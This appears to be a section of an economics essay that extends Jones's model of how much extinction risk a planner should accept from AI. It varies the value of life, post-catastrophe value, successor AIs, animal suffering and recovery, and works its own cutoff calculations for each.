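A fixed end date, a death rate and a yearly hazard all determine how many future years a planner counts. The modeller must also give each year a value, and a longer horizon adds up that value over more years. In most of the models so far, Jones's utility function gives the value of a year in which humanity survives, and a year after extinction is worth nothing.

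### A ceiling fitted to Americans today

Jones calibrates his utility function so that a year of life is worth v = 6 years of consumption to an average American today. At γ = 2, flow utility cannot exceed v + 1, or 7, so a year of life in 2100 or in the year 12,000 can never be worth more than seven sixths of an American's year now, however rich people become. The estimate of 6 is based on what people today pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, and the model extends it to every later century.

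At γ = 2 the singularity cutoff is 1/(1 + v) × 1/(1 + g0/r). The table gives the results for ordinary growth of 2% a year (own calculation, except for Jones's 7.1%):

| Value of a year of life, v | Ceiling on flow utility | Most that wealth can add to a year's value | Cutoff, r = 2% | Cutoff, r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 33% | 12.5% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 7 | 17% | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 13 | 8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

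Doubling v roughly halves the cutoff. The proportions are the same at every horizon because v affects only the first factor in the formula. If the AI also halves mortality, v matters much less, and the cutoffs at r = 2% are 34%, 30% and 28%.

With Jones's original figures, a v of 3 corresponds to a value of a statistical life of about $5 million, and a v of 12 corresponds to about $19 million (own calculation).

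The function gives implausible values for the poor. At γ = 2, flow utility reaches zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites a figure of 1.4 billion children who live on $6.85 a day or less, which is about $2,500 a year. The formula values a year of such a life at −9, which implies that death is much better, and few people living on that income would agree. Jones also mentions the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, because people must be alive to consume. At γ = 2, the formula gives a lower value than this for consumption below about $11,400 a year (own calculation).

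The function is equally restrictive about high values. For a future year to be worth ten times a year of an American's life today, a modeller who keeps γ at 2 would have to cut v to one ninth, which makes a year of life worth about six weeks of consumption. Keeping v at 6 would require a γ of about 1.02 (own calculation). Anyone who thinks future lives could be many times better than ours has to abandon either the usual range of γ or the function itself.

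### A value for the world after a catastrophe

Jones enters zero for the world after a catastrophe. Suppose instead that it keeps a fraction k of U_AI, the value of the future if the AI turns out well. The planner then uses the AI when

(1 − δ) × U_AI + δ × k × U_AI > U0,

and the cutoff becomes δ*/(1 − k), where δ* is the cutoff with zero entered. For the singularity case with γ = 2 (own calculation):

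| Fraction of value left after the catastrophe, k | Cutoff, r = 2% | Cutoff, r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 71% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| −0.5 | 4.8% | 0.45% |
| −10 | 0.65% | 0.06% |

Raising k from 0 to 0.5 doubles the cutoff. At r = 2%, once k reaches 0.93 the world after the catastrophe is as good as the world without AI, so the planner accepts any risk. A planner who is unsure about k can use its average over the possible catastrophes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 1% chance of k = −100 and a 99% chance of an empty world (k = 0) give an average k of −1, which halves the cutoff compared with k = 0.

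### Successor AIs

One reason to put k above zero is that the AI that replaced humanity might have a life worth living. Torres collects definitions of humanity that could include such an AI. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, even if they are not biological. The argument is that if wellbeing is what matters, it should not matter what kind of body or machine has it. On these definitions, an AI could kill all 8 billion people without causing human extinction, though the killing would still be a horrific crime.

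Torres objects that people who agree on avoiding "human extinction" may want opposite things. One may want to preserve *Homo sapiens* while another works to create a species to replace it. A successor might also have no moral status. Qureshi and Wiblin, introducing a December 2025 podcast interview, say we could be badly mistaken about what it would take for an AI to matter morally.

How far this doubt lowers k depends on how much the successors would be worth if they did matter. A 10% chance that they would be worth half as much as a good human future raises the cutoff only from 7.1% to 7.5%. If they would be worth ten times as much, the same 10% chance brings k to 1, and the planner would accept the certain death of everyone alive (own calculation). Multiples this large appear in the literature. Torres reports a longtermist estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people.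 A planner who counts only people now alive avoids this result, because the successors' welfare adds nothing to k.

### What extinction costs beyond the deaths

Torres separates the process of going extinct, in which people suffer and die, from the lasting state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, only the process is bad, so nothing bad would happen if an AI persuaded everyone, without coercion, to stop having children. Torres mostly holds this view but still thinks extinction at the hands of an AI would be horrendous. People who knew the world was ending would also suffer in ways that no ordinary disaster causes, because they could not hope that others would carry on.

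The pain of dying is a fixed loss, so it lowers k by less when the future at stake is worth more. Suppose this pain is as bad as ten ordinary years are good, or 60 units per person. For a planner who counts only people now alive, with an average of 40 years left, k is −0.21 and the singularity cutoff drops from 7.9% to 6.5%. For a planner who counts everyone at r = 0.1%, k is only about −0.01 and the cutoff hardly changes (own calculation).

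Further-loss views hold that being extinct is bad as well. On most of these views, the largest loss is the wellbeing of later generations, which Jones's sum already includes. Others are the end of science before it is complete, the disappearance of art and music, and the loss of the only beings we know of who can act on moral reasons. The philosopher Günther Anders added that the dead would die a "second death" when nobody was left to remember them. A utility function based on consumption has no term for these other losses. A modeller who accepts them has to enter a negative k, and its size can't be estimated from market data.

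Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than carrying on, because life contains too much suffering or because people destroy so much of the rest of nature. Most of their defenders still condemn killing. David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it comes about because people choose not to have children. Jones's formula cannot represent that condition, and it has strange implications when the future has negative value. If the future is worth −100 without AI and −120 with it, the planner refuses a safe AI but accepts one with an extinction risk above 16.7% (own calculation). The evidence behind v counts against the pessimists. People pay a lot to go on living, which suggests that most of them find their lives worth having.

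### Worse than extinction

A catastrophe that leaves people alive in permanent misery would also make k negative, perhaps far below zero. In *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism*, the philosopher Gary O'Brien (2024) gives the examples of a global totalitarian regime and a superintelligent AI that comes to value human suffering. He considers such futures relatively unlikely. If k is −10 in such a world, a 1% chance that a catastrophe takes this form lowers the cutoff only from 7.1% to 6.5%, while a 10% chance lowers it to 3.6% (own calculation).

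Some people would give such outcomes more weight than any finite k allows. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a forum post, summarises an argument that no amount of happiness can justify certain amounts of suffering. A planner who accepted this would refuse any AI with the slightest chance of causing such suffering. The planner would also have to reject doing without the AI if that carried a similar chance, and so might have no acceptable option.

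### Disasters that damage an economy

Many AI disasters would not end civilisation. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of proving harmful, in which case the harm appears after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have adopted it cannot then switch back, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output.

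In this model the best policy is to adopt slowly and learn. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage is proportional to the technology's power. In the published version (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024), this result holds for large damages.

A disaster in this economy can be worse than extinction. If the old technology's output in the first year is 1, the future is worth 50 without the new technology. If every sector adopts the new technology at the start and no disaster ever comes, the future is worth 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. If the disaster comes on the first day, those values fall to −46 and −475 (own calculation). The ratio of the disaster value to the no-disaster value, k, is −0.65 at 2.6% growth and −0.95 at 3.8%.

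This is mostly because the damage in the locked-in sectors grows with the technology forever and nobody finds a way to repair it. If those sectors could return to the old technology after 20 years, the future after the disaster would be worth 24 at the slower growth rate and 22 at the faster one (own calculation). Acemoglu and Lensman also assume a risk-neutral planner, so utility has no ceiling and each extra unit of output is worth the same. They acknowledge that risk aversion would have a first-order effect on the trade-off.

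Recovery also makes the time horizon matter less. Suppose a catastrophe in Jones's singularity case halves flow utility for a century, after which people are as well off as they would have been without it. The cutoff is 16.5% at r = 2% and 14.3% at r = 0.1%, compared with 7.1% and 0.7% for extinction (own calculation). The planner's patience barely affects the cutoff because all the damage falls within the first century. If the catastrophe instead permanently reduced people to half of today's American consumption, the cutoffs would be 25% and 2.4%, a tenfold difference, as with extinction.

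### A mediocre future

The value of survival is as uncertain as the value of catastrophe. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding extinction and AI takeover is not enough, because a future in which humanity survives could still fall far short of what is possible. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from the same series by the research organisation Forethought, approximates the value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it.

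*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a forum post, gives his illustrative figures of an 80% chance of survival (S) and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we survive (F). Removing all the risk to survival would then raise the expected value of the future by 2 percentage points, and so would raising F from 10% to 12.5%. According to the post, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is doubt about whether anyone can raise F.

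People disagree about what the best future would contain, which is one reason to expect a low F. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a post on LessWrong, uses population as an example. On the total view, the ideal might be a vast number of beings with fairly modest lives, and a small, very happy population would miss almost all of the possible value. Other theories imply the opposite, so a society that follows the wrong one could lose nearly everything without noticing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding that the expected value of the future is barely above zero, because people can aim for rare outcomes, just as they design and build aeroplanes even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

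A low F does not by itself change the risk cutoff for AI. If the futures with and without AI both reach 10% of their potential, the 10% cancels out of the comparison. The cutoff changes when AI changes F. If AI raised F from 10% to 12.5%, the singularity cutoff would rise to 26% at r = 2% and 21% at r = 0.1%. If AI lowered F to 9%, the planner would refuse it even with no extinction risk (own calculation). A permanent change in F lasts as long as the loss from extinction, so a patient planner cares about it much more than about faster growth.

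The essays also conflict with Jones's ceiling on flow utility. At γ = 2, an average American already has six sevenths of the maximum. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse suggests that our own world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. He adds that such a world need not be barren or neutral. The two positions differ partly because Jones varies only consumption and lifespan, while MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider who exists, in what numbers and with what values.

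### Animals

Human wellbeing may also be the smaller part of the total. O'Brien estimates that there are between 10 trillion and more than a quadrillion nonhuman vertebrates. He assumes that most wild animals live bad lives, because most die young and painfully. His deliberately cautious estimate is that 10 trillion wild animals die each year after one minute of net suffering, which adds up to about 18 million years of suffering annually. He estimates that animals used for food endure about 16 billion years of suffering annually. All humans together live about 8 billion years of life a year.

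These numbers could push the cutoff either way. Only the difference that human survival makes to animals matters, because suffering that is the same in all three futures drops out. Suppose the suffering from animal farming cancels half the value of human life and would end with humanity. Then k is 0.5, and the singularity cutoff at r = 2% rises to 14.3%. If future people would instead relieve the same amount of wild animal suffering, which extinction would leave in place, k is −0.5 and the cutoff falls to 4.8% (own calculation).

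Andrew Leigh's lecture, on the Australian Treasury website, concludes from O'Brien's work that human survival might matter to animals mainly because later generations could reduce their suffering. O'Brien also describes ways people could increase that suffering. Settlers might take livestock to other planets, or microbes on their spacecraft might evolve into new populations of suffering animals. He thinks the values people hold before they settle space may determine which of these futures comes about. Sivula (2025), in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, finds merit in O'Brien's core argument but criticises parts of it, and would extend moral concern to environmental values too.

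### A tenth of humanity, or a one-in-ten chance

Jones's planner treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. Many people reject this equivalence, and by the planner's own arithmetic it fails if populations recover. They don't recover in Jones's model because births are proportional to population, so if a tenth of humanity dies, every later generation is a tenth smaller. The total across generations then falls by 10%, the same as the expected fall from a 10% chance of extinction.

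Populations can grow back. The Black Death killed about one in three Europeans, but Europe later had more people than before. If the population gap closed at 2% a year and living standards stayed constant, a 10% chance of extinction would be twice as bad as the certain death of a tenth of humanity at a discount rate of 2%, and 21 times as bad at 0.1% (own calculation).

Other objections have nothing to do with recovery. Derek Parfit held that the difference between 99% and 100% of humanity dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because humanity's future ends only if everyone dies. Torres, who puts no value on that future in itself, sees the difference between 99% and 100% as one of degree. Intuitions about certain deaths can also point the other way, as when a reader of Bostrom's paper objected to killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for centuries.

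A planner who counts extinction as twice as bad as Jones does sets k at −1. At r = 2%, this lowers the singularity cutoff from 7.1% to 3.6%, and the cutoff with halved mortality from 30% to 15% (own calculation). Data on the value of a statistical life cannot show whether two is the right multiple, since they cover only risks to people's own lives.
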